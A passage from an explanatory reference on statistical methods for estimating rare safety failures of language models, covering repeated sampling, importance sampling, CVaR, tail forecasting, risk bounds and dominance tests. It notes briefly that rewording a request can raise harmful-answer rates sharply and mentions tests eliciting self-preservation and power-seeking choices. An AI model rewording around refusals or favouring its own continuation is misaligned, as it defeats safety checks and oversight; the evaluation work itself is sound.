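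Broadwater first ran a shallow test in the style of ordinary benchmarks, with three answers per prompt at temperature 0. An acceptable answer scored 1, an answer that neither refused outright nor gave harmful content scored 0.5, and a harmful or incoherent one scored 0. The deep test collected 100 answers per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8, and counted everything except an acceptable answer as a failure. For two of the models, the results at temperature 0 were

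| | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow score (1 is best) | 0.978 | 0.989 |
| Deep failure rate | 19.5% | 7.8% |
| of which harmful | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| of which no explicit refusal | 14.1% | 0.5% |
| of which incoherent | 0% | 6.1% |

Two models had almost the same shallow score, but one's deep failure rate was 2.5 times the other's. Broadwater translates these rates into about 19,500 and 7,800 failures per 100,000 queries.

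Most of this contrast must come from some difference between the two tests other than the number of answers, perhaps in the scoring. Three answers per prompt should give the same average as a hundred, apart from chance, which would rarely move either score by more than about 0.03. But the deep test's labels, scored on the shallow scale, would give Gemma 0.876 and GPT-OSS 0.924, far below their published shallow scores.

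The gap between the models also depends on what counts as a failure. Gemma fails 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS on the broad definition, 4.2 times as often if only harmful answers count, and 11.4 times as often if the count also includes answers without an explicit refusal but excludes incoherent ones. Raising the temperature, which makes answers more random, did not always increase failures. Three models changed little between temperatures 0 and 0.8, while GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% to 3%. Most of that drop must have come from fewer incoherent answers, because its other failures accounted for less than two percentage points at temperature 0.

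The stronger evidence for repeated sampling is that failures fall unevenly across prompts. A companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), reports an average failure rate of 14.4% in a shallow test, with no failure in three tries for 81.7% of prompt-model pairs. That share would have been only 63% if every pair had carried the same 14.4% risk, and 85.6% if each pair had either always failed or never failed. The observed share is much closer to the second figure, so these models were much more like B than like A.

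The companion paper also describes failure probabilities as rising with the number of answers until they settle after 20 to 50. The share of prompts with at least one failure does rise with more answers, as the formula predicts, but the average failure rate should not, since the hundredth answer is no more likely to fail than the first. The benefit of collecting more answers is a better estimate for each prompt, and this is cheap for models of this size. Broadwater puts the cost of testing 225 prompts at about $0.06 with three answers each and $0.95 with 50.

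Fifty answers are still too few to catch rare failures reliably. A prompt that fails once in 1,000 tries would pass all 50 about 95% of the time.

### Ten thousand answers per query

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, ICML 2026) looked for much rarer failures. The team sent 313 harmful queries from the StrongREJECT benchmark as written, without any attack technique, and collected 10,000 answers to each from five open-weight models. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the team counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

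| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, one try | Queries with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The team generated the single answers at temperature 0 and the 10,000 at temperature 1, so the two columns differ in temperature as well as number of tries. The ranking of models also depended on the number of answers per query. With few answers, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 it had done so for more.

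A query counts toward the 74.0% even if Llama gives only one harmful answer to it in 10,000. Hardly anyone will ask the same thing 10,000 times, so the figure doesn't mean that Llama is unsafe on three-quarters of harmful queries in everyday use. It matters more to a company whose model answers millions of people. If a query has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer and users send it 10,000 times a day, the company should expect about one harmful answer to it every day.

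### When the judge raises the false alarms

With so many answers, a very small error rate in the judge could produce results like these by itself. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge flags one answer in 10,000 as harmful. By the k-tries formula, 63% of queries would then have at least one flagged answer after 10,000 tries, which is almost exactly Qwen's figure.

Angell and colleagues acknowledge that AI judges make mistakes and hope for better ones, but they don't correct for false alarms. The judge flagged at least one of Olmo's answers on only 17.9% of queries. If its false-alarm rate is the same for every model and query, that rate can't be much above 2 in 100,000. Even at that rate, about 68% of the queries to Llama-3.1-8B would have produced at least one truly harmful answer.

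The weak point in this argument is the assumption that the judge's error rate is uniform. A judge is more likely to misread long, hedged replies than a short refusal that is worded the same way every time. Larsen's judge gave different labels to the two answers in 0.44% of pairs of identical answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B. That was a different judge choosing among three labels, so the numbers don't carry over directly, but they make an error rate of 1 in 10,000 look optimistic.

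A smaller experiment shows how much the choice of judge can matter. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. With one answer per request, none of their three judging methods found a failure. With 100 answers per request, the share of requests with at least one failure was 100% according to a search for refusal phrases, 80% according to a trained classifier and 50% according to an AI judge with detailed criteria. The researchers put the share at about 42% after reading the answers themselves, a check they call informal. Some of the answers judged harmful were incoherent text containing words from the request.

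Repeated sampling finds real failures, but it also accumulates the judge's mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the same problem for attacks that pick the best of many answers. For the rarest failures, a person could check the judge by reading at least one flagged answer per query, since Olmo had flagged answers on only 56 queries.

### Importance sampling

Ten thousand answers to each of 313 queries come to more than three million answers per model. Angell and colleagues reduce this number with importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They draw answers from a less safe model that often gives harmful ones, then weight each answer to correct for the change of model.

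For one prompt, let f(x) be the probability that the tested model gives the answer x, and g(x) the probability that the stand-in does. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge calls x harmful and 0 otherwise. The per-prompt failure probability is the sum of f(x)h(x) over all possible answers. Multiplying and dividing by g(x) leaves it unchanged:

p = Σ f(x) h(x) = Σ g(x) × [f(x) / g(x)] × h(x).

The right-hand side is an average over answers from the stand-in. The tester can therefore draw n answers x₁, …, xₙ from the stand-in and estimate p as

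(1/n) × Σ h(xᵢ) × f(xᵢ) / g(xᵢ).

Suppose only one harmful answer exists. The tested model gives it once in 10,000 tries and the stand-in gives it half the time, so the answer's weight is 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. Among 500 answers from the stand-in, about 250 will be harmful, and the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the tested model's true rate. If the tester had drawn 500 answers from the tested model instead, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

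Real models can give a vast number of harmful answers, each with its own weight. The stand-in must be able to produce every harmful answer that the tested model might give. If it rarely produces one that the tested model is much more likely to give, the estimate will usually be too low, then jump when that answer appears with a huge weight. The stand-in should therefore be less safe than the tested model but otherwise as similar to it as possible.

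Angell and colleagues report that their method matched the estimates from plain repeated sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and that 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Their main comparison leaves out queries that never failed in 10,000 tries, because plain sampling gives no useful figure for these. Some estimates therefore can't be checked in practice, such as one of 5 in a trillion for a query to Phi-4. The agreement between the two methods also doesn't rule out false alarms, since both rely on the same judge.

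The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models seldom have. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the tested model, without using a stand-in. They periodically shift their effort towards the partial answers that seem most likely to end in failure.

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, keep the less safe model but blend it with the original in varying proportions. They measure failure rates on blends where failures are still common, then extend the trend to the original model. They tested this on Qwen 3 4B, using prompts that hadn't failed in 100 tries. Their method matched plain sampling at identifying prompts that would fail at least once in 100,000 tries, while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it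 beat importance sampling. The test covered one small model and measured how well the method sorts prompts, which is easier than estimating each prompt's failure probability accurately. They also caution that the trend is an empirical pattern that may not hold elsewhere.

### A small change in wording

Because their estimates take little compute, Angell and colleagues could test how much p depends on the exact wording of a query. They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 queries, with no attempt to trick the tested model. Some paraphrases changed the failure probability by several orders of magnitude. For a query about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Qwen2.5-7B would give a harmful answer was 0.0002 with the original wording and 0.45 with the worst paraphrase.

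The team checked this with plain sampling on 100 of the queries, drawing 100 answers to each original and 100 to its worst paraphrase. With the paraphrases, the share of queries with at least one harmful answer rose from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4. Picking the worst of 25 versions gives a high figure, but a persistent user can do the same by rewording a request until it gets a harmful answer.

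A per-prompt failure probability therefore describes one wording and is weak evidence about the topic as a whole. If B were a real model, the 980 prompts on which it almost never fails might have close paraphrases on which it fails half the time. Sampling a thousand answers to one prompt would not reveal these paraphrases, so a tester with a fixed budget has to divide it between repeating prompts and trying new wordings.

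## Measuring the worst cases: quantiles and conditional value at risk

A tester who has a failure probability or a severity score for every prompt still needs a few numbers to summarize the worst scores in a report. Banks have the same problem with financial losses, and AI researchers have borrowed two of their measures, value at risk and conditional value at risk.

### A quantile and a tail average

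Value at risk (VaR) at level β is another name for the β quantile, the smallest x for which F(x) ≥ β.

CVaR averages all the quantiles above that level. If Q(u) is the quantile at level u, then

CVaR_β = 1/(1 − β) × ∫ Q(u) du, taken from u = β to u = 1.

With β = 0.95, this is the mean harm over the worst 5% of prompts. Model A fails on every prompt with probability 0.02, so its VaR and CVaR are 0.02 at every level. The worst 50 of model B's 1,000 prompts are its 20 bad ones and 30 ordinary ones, which gives

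CVaR_0.95 = (20 × 0.951 + 30 × 0.001) / 50 = 0.381.

| Prompts in the tail | Model B's VaR | Model B's CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 0.001 | 0.191 |
| Worst 5% | 0.001 | 0.381 |
| Worst 2% | 0.001 | 0.951 |
| Worst 1% | 0.951 | 0.951 |

By the 95th percentile, B is 20 times better than A, but by CVaR over the same 5%, it is 19 times worse.

CVaR is still an average, so it can dilute failures too. B's worst 10% of prompts includes its 20 bad prompts and 80 on which it almost never fails. A model that failed on each of 50 prompts with probability 0.381 would have the same CVaR over the worst 5% as B. Reporting CVaR at several tail sizes helps distinguish such models, and a comparison called second-order dominance uses every tail size.

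CVaR also requires the tester to repeat the prompts or grade the answers by severity. Otherwise, it adds no information to the ordinary failure rate. If a tester asks each prompt once, marks each answer pass or fail, and finds that 2% fail, the worst 5% of prompts contain all the failures, so the CVaR is 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4. Any model with a 2% failure rate, including A and B, gets the same CVaR. Below a 5% failure rate, this CVaR is the ordinary rate multiplied by 20.

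The exact definition of CVaR matters when many prompts have the same score. Some papers define it as the mean of all values at or above VaR. All of B's prompts score at least 0.001, so this definition averages all of them and gives 0.02, which hides the problem. Averaging only the values strictly above VaR gives 0.951. The quantile formula avoids both errors because it always averages exactly 5% of the prompts.

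### SHARP and its headline claim

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, used CVaR to compare 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts, with one answer per prompt. Three judge models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) scored each answer without knowing which model wrote it. The scores covered four dimensions of harm: bias, fairness, ethics and epistemic reliability, which concerns whether an answer is factually sound. The researchers combined the judges' scores in a way that gives extra weight to the harshest judge, so that each answer had four scores h₁ to h₄ between 0 and 1. They then calculated

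H = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄)

L = −log(1 − H).

An answer that scores 0.1 on every dimension has a log-risk L of 0.42, and one that scores 0.5 on every dimension has 2.77. The main measure is the CVaR of L over the worst 5% of prompts, about 45 of them. The last column below shows the share of a model's total log-risk that comes from those prompts, calculated as 0.05 × CVaR / mean.

| Model | Mean log-risk | CVaR, worst 5% | Share of total from worst 5% |
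|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.157 | 1.689 | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.868 | 35% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.589 | 3.895 | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.519 | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.209 | 5.286 | 22% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.296 | 5.735 | 22% |
| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.988 | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.968 | 7.934 | 20% |
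| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 | 19% |

Abhishek and colleagues report that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in their tails, but their results don't support this for conditional value at risk (CVaR). Among models whose mean risks are within 10% of each other, the largest difference in CVaR is 13%, between GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral Large. Whenever one model's CVaR is at least twice another's, its mean risk is at least 2.8 times as high.

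The rankings by mean and by CVaR are also almost identical. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro change places, and the 95% intervals for their CVaRs overlap widely (3.30 to 4.25 and 3.15 to 3.83), so that swap may be due to chance. The researchers give GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek Chat as an example of a changed decision, but the two models rank seventh and eighth on both measures, and the researchers could not distinguish their CVaRs in their own test.

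They also describe the gaps between models as much larger in the tail than in the mean. That is true of differences in score but not of ratios. The worst model's mean is about 14 times the best model's, while its CVaR is about 5 times the best model's. Neither comparison is very informative, because the result depends on the scale. On the bounded score H, the worst model's CVaR is only 1.3 times the best model's. The log scale greatly stretches the top end. Raising one dimension from 0.99 to the maximum of 1 adds as much log-risk as raising it from 0 to 0.9999, so a few maximal scores can dominate a model's CVaR.

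CVaR added almost no information beyond the mean for ranking these 11 models. This is weak evidence about tail measures in general, because the models differ so much in overall quality that almost any sensible measure would rank them similarly. CVaR is most useful for choosing between models with nearly equal means, and SHARP has only a few such pairs.

The tail results are more informative about individual models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has over half of its total log-risk in the worst 5% of prompts, compared with a fifth for Llama 3.1 405B. A developer improving Claude Sonnet 4.5 could therefore start with about 45 prompts, while Llama's problems are spread across many more. Because L is a sum over the four dimensions, the team could also calculate how much each one contributed to the tail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro have nearly the same CVaR, but poor epistemic reliability accounts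 for 33% of Claude's and 18% of Gemini's. Bias is the largest part of Gemini's.

Two of the judges were also among the models being evaluated, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ranked first. Removing it as a judge changed the order of only three of the 55 pairs of models. A refusal can earn a low harm score, so a good result may partly reflect unhelpfulness. Abhishek and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend sorting models into broad risk tiers instead of relying on exact ranks.

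### Extreme value theory

CVaR calculated from a test reflects only the prompts in that test, and some harms are too rare to appear there. Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that estimates the probability of events more extreme than any in the data, such as a flood higher than any on record. A common version has four steps.

1. Choose a high threshold, such as the 95th percentile, and keep only the scores above it.
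2. Subtract the threshold from each of these scores to get its excess, y.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto curve, which gives the share of excesses larger than y as (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).
4. Read off the shape ξ, which describes how quickly the tail dies away. (The other parameter, σ, sets the scale.)

The method works because, for a very wide range of distributions, the excesses come close to a curve in this family as the threshold rises. A positive ξ means a heavy tail, in which extreme values remain fairly likely. When ξ = 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential decline. A negative ξ means the scores have an upper limit.

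Extrapolation depends heavily on the shape parameter ξ. With σ = 1, the share of excesses larger than 10 is 1 in 36 for ξ = 0.5 and about 1 in 22,000 for ξ = 0. For ξ = −0.5 it is zero, because no excess can be larger than 2.

### Forecasting failures at deployment scale

A company may test a model on a thousand queries and then receive billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a method related to the one above to predict how bad the worst query would be in a set much larger than the one tested. Most of the team worked at Anthropic.

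They began with each query's elicitation probability p, the per-prompt failure probability for a particular behaviour. (Angell and colleagues estimated the same quantity for single prompts.) They converted p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which has no upper limit. If the tail has the exponential shape, the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. They fitted that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it.

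This means that −log p for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has p = 0.0001 and the worst of 1,000 has p = 0.001. Then −log p has fallen from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. At the same rate, the worst of 10,000 queries should have −log p = 5.18, or p = 0.006, and the worst of 100,000 should have p = 0.02. One of the deployed queries would then produce the failure about once in every 50 tries, even though the failure almost never appears in the test.

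For the main experiment, a model generated queries asking for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers made forecasts for two Claude models and their base versions from tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, then checked them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, 72% were, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by more than 3,000-fold on average, although the probabilities were mostly tiny.

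A safety team should worry most about forecasts that are too low. The method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. So fitting the tail separately from ordinary cases helps.

Most of these tests used the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute but is less realistic than judging whole answers. In a smaller test, the team sampled at least 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query's probability of producing the keyword would exceed one half. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions, where it forecast choices that suggested power-seeking or self-preservation. Those tests varied the system prompt instead of the query.

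Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude and assumed that deployed queries come from the same source as the test queries. The method also assumes that the worst queries lie on the same smooth curve as the moderately bad ones. A model with an isolated weakness like B's could violate this second assumption. If the weakness affected one query in 10,000, a test of 1,000 queries would miss it about 90% of the time, and evaluators could not then infer it from the ten highest scores.

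Another approach is to search for rare cases in stages and keep track of their probability. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, start with random prompts, keep those with the most severe responses, generate similar prompts that are at least as severe, and repeat. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, an event beyond the third cut has a probability of about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. The team induced extremely long responses this way and estimated their probability with as few as 200 queries. Plain sampling with that many queries would rarely find even one. But the prompts come from random points in another model's vocabulary space, so the probabilities are useful for comparing models under the same conditions and don't estimate how often real users would see the behaviour.

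Testing multi-step tasks takes many model calls because each run needs several. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes a method intended to reduce this number. It runs a small pilot, works out which steps add most to the uncertainty about CVaR, and allocates most of the remaining budget to those steps.

### When the shape of a tail is an artefact

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, asked whether ξ can distinguish models that already match in both mean and CVaR. Zhou fixed the rules in advance, a practice called pre-registration. Two models were comparable only if

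- their mean scores were practically equal
- their CVaRs over the worst 10% were practically equal
- each had at least 500 scores above the threshold
- the Pareto curve fitted both sets of scores
- the estimated shapes stayed stable when the threshold moved slightly.

A difference then counted only if it was larger than 0.10 and the confidence intervals for the two shapes did not overlap.

Zhou tested four open-weight models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, on 30,000 prompts each from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that can lead to toxic text. A classifier called Detoxify scored the toxicity of each completion from 0 to 1.

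A pilot with 2,000 prompts compared one model, Qwen2.5-3B, with and without random noise in its input, and the noise appeared to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009. The pilot had only 100 scores above the threshold, and the standard error of the difference was about 0.26 by the formula Zhou uses, so a difference of 0.28 could easily have arisen by chance. The Pareto curve fitted the pilot data well, which shows that a good fit doesn't guarantee a reliable estimate of ξ.

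On the full data, the estimates of ξ for the four models were between 0.91 and 1.21. These values indicate very heavy tails, which are impossible for a score with a maximum of 1. Many toxic completions clustered just below that limit. A fictional threat, a rant about a football club and a quoted argument all scored between 0.995 and 0.998. For Mistral Nemo, moving the threshold from the 95th to the 99th percentile changed ξ from 1.21 to −1.01.

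Zhou corrected this by converting each score s to log(s / (1 − s)), which has no upper limit. At the 99th percentile, the Pareto curve then fitted the scores from all four models, and ξ fell to between −0.18 and 0. Zhou calls these the true tails, but the new scale isn't a natural measure of harm either. As with SHARP's log-risk, a tail can look heavy or light depending on how the researcher transforms the score.

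At the 97th percentile threshold, Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B seemed to differ in shape by 0.139, and the comparison met every condition except stability. Qwen's estimates varied so much between nearby thresholds that the difference was probably noise. Someone who had tested only the 97th percentile could have reported the difference as real.

In the final analysis, only those two models were similar enough to compare. Their shapes differed by 0.095, just under the limit, and their intervals overlapped. This is weak evidence that shape adds nothing. The comparison used the top 1% of scores, or about 300 per model, but the protocol required at least 500, so strictly there was no pair left to test. When Zhou rescored the completions by how improbable their wording was under another model, the Pareto curve did not fit the scores for any of the models.

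The study gives much more reason to distrust an estimated tail shape than to distrust tail measures in general. CVaR doesn't require a tail shape, and Zhou considers tail averages the appropriate choice for data like these. Jones and colleagues avoid some of these problems in their forecasts by transforming the probabilities first, assuming one shape instead of estimating it, and checking the predictions against larger sets. But their forecasts also rely on only ten scores at a time.

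### Bounds with a guarantee

A measured CVaR can be too low because the test happened to miss some bad prompts. In *Quantile Risk Control*, Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022) showed how to calculate an upper limit on the true CVaR that holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%, without assuming any particular shape for the distribution.

The method sorts the n harm scores from a test. For the kth smallest score, it calculates a lower limit on F, the share of all possible prompts that are no worse than that score. These limits don't depend on the shape of F, and in at least 95% of tests they all hold at once. Together they form a staircase. When F is at least as high as the staircase everywhere, every true quantile is at most as bad as the one read from the staircase. The same is true of every weighted average of quantiles, including the mean, VaR and CVaR. Because one staircase gives upper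 limits for all these measures together, an auditor can choose the measure after seeing the results.

Above the highest observed score the data say nothing, so the method has to assume the worst possible value. This can make the limits very loose. Suppose a tester somehow knows the exact failure probability of each of 1,000 prompts for model A, all equal to 0.02. A simple staircase, based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, sets every floor 0.039 below the observed share. Up to 3.9% of all prompts might then have a failure probability of 1, and the limit on CVaR over the worst 5% is

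(0.039 × 1 + 0.011 × 0.02) / 0.05 = 0.78,

although the measured CVaR is 0.02. A floor that uses only the highest score is much tighter there. With 95% confidence, at least 99.7% of all prompts are no worse than the worst of 1,000, which lowers the limit to about 0.08.

Snell and colleagues developed a staircase that similarly concentrates on the high quantiles. In a test on labelling objects in photographs, it guaranteed a CVaR of at most 0.419 over the worst 10% of images, while the actual value was 0.207. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov version guaranteed only that the CVaR was at most 0.971. Limits on the mean were much closer to the actual value of 0.048, and the best method gave 0.055. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) also notes that the original approach often overestimates risk.

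Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Risk Control*, applied these limits to language models. They used 3,500 user queries to choose a chatbot's system prompt from 20 candidates. Each candidate had to keep toxicity at or below 0.05 for 92.5% of answers, with 95% confidence. From those that passed, they picked the one with the most helpful answers.

The candidate system prompt with the most helpful answers overall broke the limit. The answer at its 92.5th percentile suggested using a bomb to sabotage a roller coaster. The method selected another friendly prompt with slightly different wording, and with that prompt the chatbot refused the same request. Sometimes no candidate passes, and the developer then has to improve the model or accept a weaker limit.

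The guarantee covers only what the developer specifies, so a limit at the 92.5th percentile allows any level of toxicity in the remaining 7.5% of answers, or 75,000 in every million. Model B would easily pass a similar limit on failure probabilities. A limit on CVaR would be more suitable but harder to meet because of the looseness described above.

The guarantee also requires that the test queries be independent draws from the same population as the real ones, that the harm score have a known maximum, and that the temperature match the one in use. The score must measure the harm that matters. If Detoxify gives a polite but dangerous answer a low score, the guarantee will limit Detoxify's score but not the danger. Even when these conditions are met, the guarantee does not protect any particular person, since all of the worst answers could go to the same few users.

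Zollo and colleagues partly relaxed the assumption about matching queries. Their extended method gives more weight to scored queries that resemble a sample of unscored queries from the new population. They tested it with ordinary chatbot queries and deliberately harmful ones. A limit based only on the ordinary queries put the median toxicity at no more than 0.00078, but the actual median on the harmful set was 0.00083. The adjusted limit, 0.0154, was high enough to cover the actual value but was about 19 times as large. These limits were for the median, which is much easier to bound than the tail. The adjustment also needs a representative sample of the new queries, which developers can't collect for attacks nobody has invented yet.

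## Comparing whole distributions: stochastic dominance tests

Reporting a quantile or a CVaR requires choosing a tail size, and that choice can determine which model looks safer. Stochastic dominance avoids the choice by comparing two models at every harm level or every tail size. Economists have long used it to compare incomes and investments. Its drawback is that sometimes neither model dominates the other.

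### First and second order

Model X dominates model Y at first order if, at every harm level x, X has no larger a share of prompts above x than Y:

F_X(x) ≥ F_Y(x) for every x.

It follows that every quantile of X is at or below the same quantile of Y, and that X has no higher a failure rate wherever the judge places the cut-off. If a tester plots harm on the horizontal axis and F on the vertical axis, X's curve never runs below Y's. Everyone who prefers less harm to more will then agree that X is at least as good, however they weigh one level of harm against another. (Economists usually compare good things, such as income, so their inequalities point the other way.)

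X dominates Y at second order if its CVaR is no larger at any tail size. An equivalent condition uses the average amount by which harm h exceeds a level x, counting prompts below x as zero:

average of max(h − x, 0) for X ≤ average of max(h − x, 0) for Y, for every x.

Second-order dominance is easier to achieve than first-order dominance, but fewer people have to accept the resulting ranking. It applies to anyone who considers each further step up the severity scale at least as bad as the step before. First-order dominance always implies second-order dominance.

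For the invented models, harm is each prompt's failure probability. A's curve stays at 0 until harm reaches 0.02, then jumps to 1. B's curve jumps to 0.98 at 0.001, stays flat until 0.951, then rises to 1. The curves cross at 0.02, so neither model dominates at first order. A second plot shows CVaR against tail size. A is a flat line at 0.02. B starts at 0.951, falls once the tail is larger than 2% of prompts, and meets A only when the tail includes every prompt, so A dominates B at second order.

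A tester who cares mainly about how many prompts ever produce a failure can reasonably reject that result and prefer B. A is less likely to give two harmful answers in two tries at a prompt, but B is less likely to give at least one in ten tries. The first probability is p², which rises increasingly fast with p. The second flattens as p grows, so it doesn't weigh high failure probabilities proportionally.

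Some common summaries can contradict dominance. Suppose one model's harm is always 1, and another's is 0 on half the prompts and 1 on the rest. The second model dominates at first order, but it scores worse on the mean plus twice the standard deviation, at 1.5 against 1 for the first model. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) lists the standard deviation as inconsistent with second-order dominance for this reason, while CVaR is consistent with it.

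### What the scores have to contain

Pass-or-fail labels reduce a dominance test to a comparison of means. If every score is 0 or 1, the failure rate determines the whole distribution, so the model with the lower failure rate dominates at both first and second order. With one such label per prompt, A and B have the same failure rate and therefore the same distribution. To distinguish them, the tester needs graded scores or repeated answers to each prompt.

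Five answers per prompt are enough to show the crossing, since more of A's prompts fail at least once but more of B's fail repeatedly. The comparison needs the same number of answers per prompt from both models, because failure rates estimated from fewer answers are more spread out. The worst 2% of A's prompts actually fail 2% of the time, but they would appear to fail every time with one answer per prompt and about 24% of the time with five.

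Graded scores raise a different problem, since nobody knows whether a severity score of 9 is three times as bad as a score of 3. First-order dominance results don't depend on the answer, because any relabelling of the scale that keeps the scores in the same order moves both curves together, and the higher curve stays higher.

Second-order results can change when the severity scale changes, even if the order of the answers stays the same. The two chatbots introduced at the start of this reference had the same mean severity over ten answers, 1.8. The first chatbot's worst answer scored 9, while none of the second's scored above 2, and the second dominates at second order. If the judge's scale labels the worst answer 4 instead of 9, the first chatbot's mean falls to 1.3. The second then has the higher mean and no longer dominates. The first doesn't dominate either, because it still has the worst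 single answer. Anyone making a second-order claim about severity scores therefore has to defend the scale. Failure probabilities are easier to use because they have a natural scale.

### A test, step by step

Curves from a sample of prompts can differ by chance, so a tester needs a significance test. Every test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim the tester keeps unless the data contradict it, and the most common one here is that X dominates Y. A simple test for first-order dominance has four steps.

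1. Give both models the same prompts and estimate F_X and F_Y.
2. At each harm level, calculate F_Y − F_X, and record the largest value as D. This is the largest violation of the claim that X dominates. If there is no violation, D is 0.
3. Draw a new sample of the same size from the tested prompts, with replacement, keeping both models' scores for a prompt together. Calculate the gap between the new curves, subtract the original gap at each harm level, and record the largest value. Repeat this about 1,000 times. These values show how large a violation chance alone would produce.
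4. Reject the claim that X dominates if D is larger than 95% of them.

The resampling in step 3 is a bootstrap. Barrett and Donald (2003), in *Consistent Tests for Stochastic Dominance*, justified several simulation and bootstrap methods for tests of this kind. For a second-order test, the tester replaces the two distribution functions with the curves of average excess harm.

Keeping each prompt's scores together matters because models tend to do badly on the same prompts. *Consistent Testing for Stochastic Dominance under General Sampling Schemes* (Linton, Maasoumi and Whang, 2003) was the first paper to allow for general dependence between the options being compared. It used subsampling, which repeats the calculation on many smaller parts of the data.

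Suppose a tester knows the exact failure probabilities of A and B on 1,000 prompts and tests whether B dominates A at first order. The largest violation is 0.02, because 2% of B's prompts and none of A's have failure probabilities above, say, 0.5. B has 20 of these bad prompts, and only about one bootstrap sample in twenty contains more than 27 or 28, so the rejection threshold is roughly 0.008 and the tester rejects the claim. The opposite claim, that A dominates B, has a violation of 0.98 and is also rejected, so the curves cross. At second order, the tester can reject the claim that B dominates A but finds no violation of the claim that A dominates B.

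### Which claim has to be proved

Failing to find a violation does not prove dominance. A test with 20 prompts would seldom reject the null hypothesis, so a developer who treated "not rejected" as "safer" would benefit from running a small test. When the aim is to establish dominance, *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance* (Davidson and Duclos, 2008) recommends the opposite null hypothesis, that X does not dominate Y. If the data contradict it, dominance is the only possibility left.

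This is a much stricter test. At each harm level, the tester divides the gap F_X − F_Y by its standard error to get a t statistic. The gap has to be convincingly positive everywhere, so the smallest t statistic must exceed about 1.64 for significance at the 5% level. The data can easily provide too little evidence for one test to reject dominance and too little for the other to establish it.

Dominance is still a useful null hypothesis when there is good reason to expect it. Arvanitis, McGee and Post (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood Tests for Pairwise Stochastic Dominance*, give the example of an investment portfolio built to dominate a benchmark. Their test measures how far the data would have to be reweighted to satisfy dominance, which combines evidence from several harm levels (in their case, levels of return) instead of using the largest violation. They applied it to ten stock-option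 strategies that trade gains against protection, so none should dominate another. It rejected dominance for substantially more pairs than two older tests did. An older test may therefore fail to reject dominance just because it isn't sensitive enough.

### Why nobody can establish dominance in the extreme tail

With continuous scores, Davidson and Duclos show that a tester can never reject non-dominance over the whole range, however large the sample. Suppose X really is safer and both models answered n prompts. The most harmful answer in the whole test came from Y. Just below that answer's score, Y has one answer out of n above the line and X has none, so

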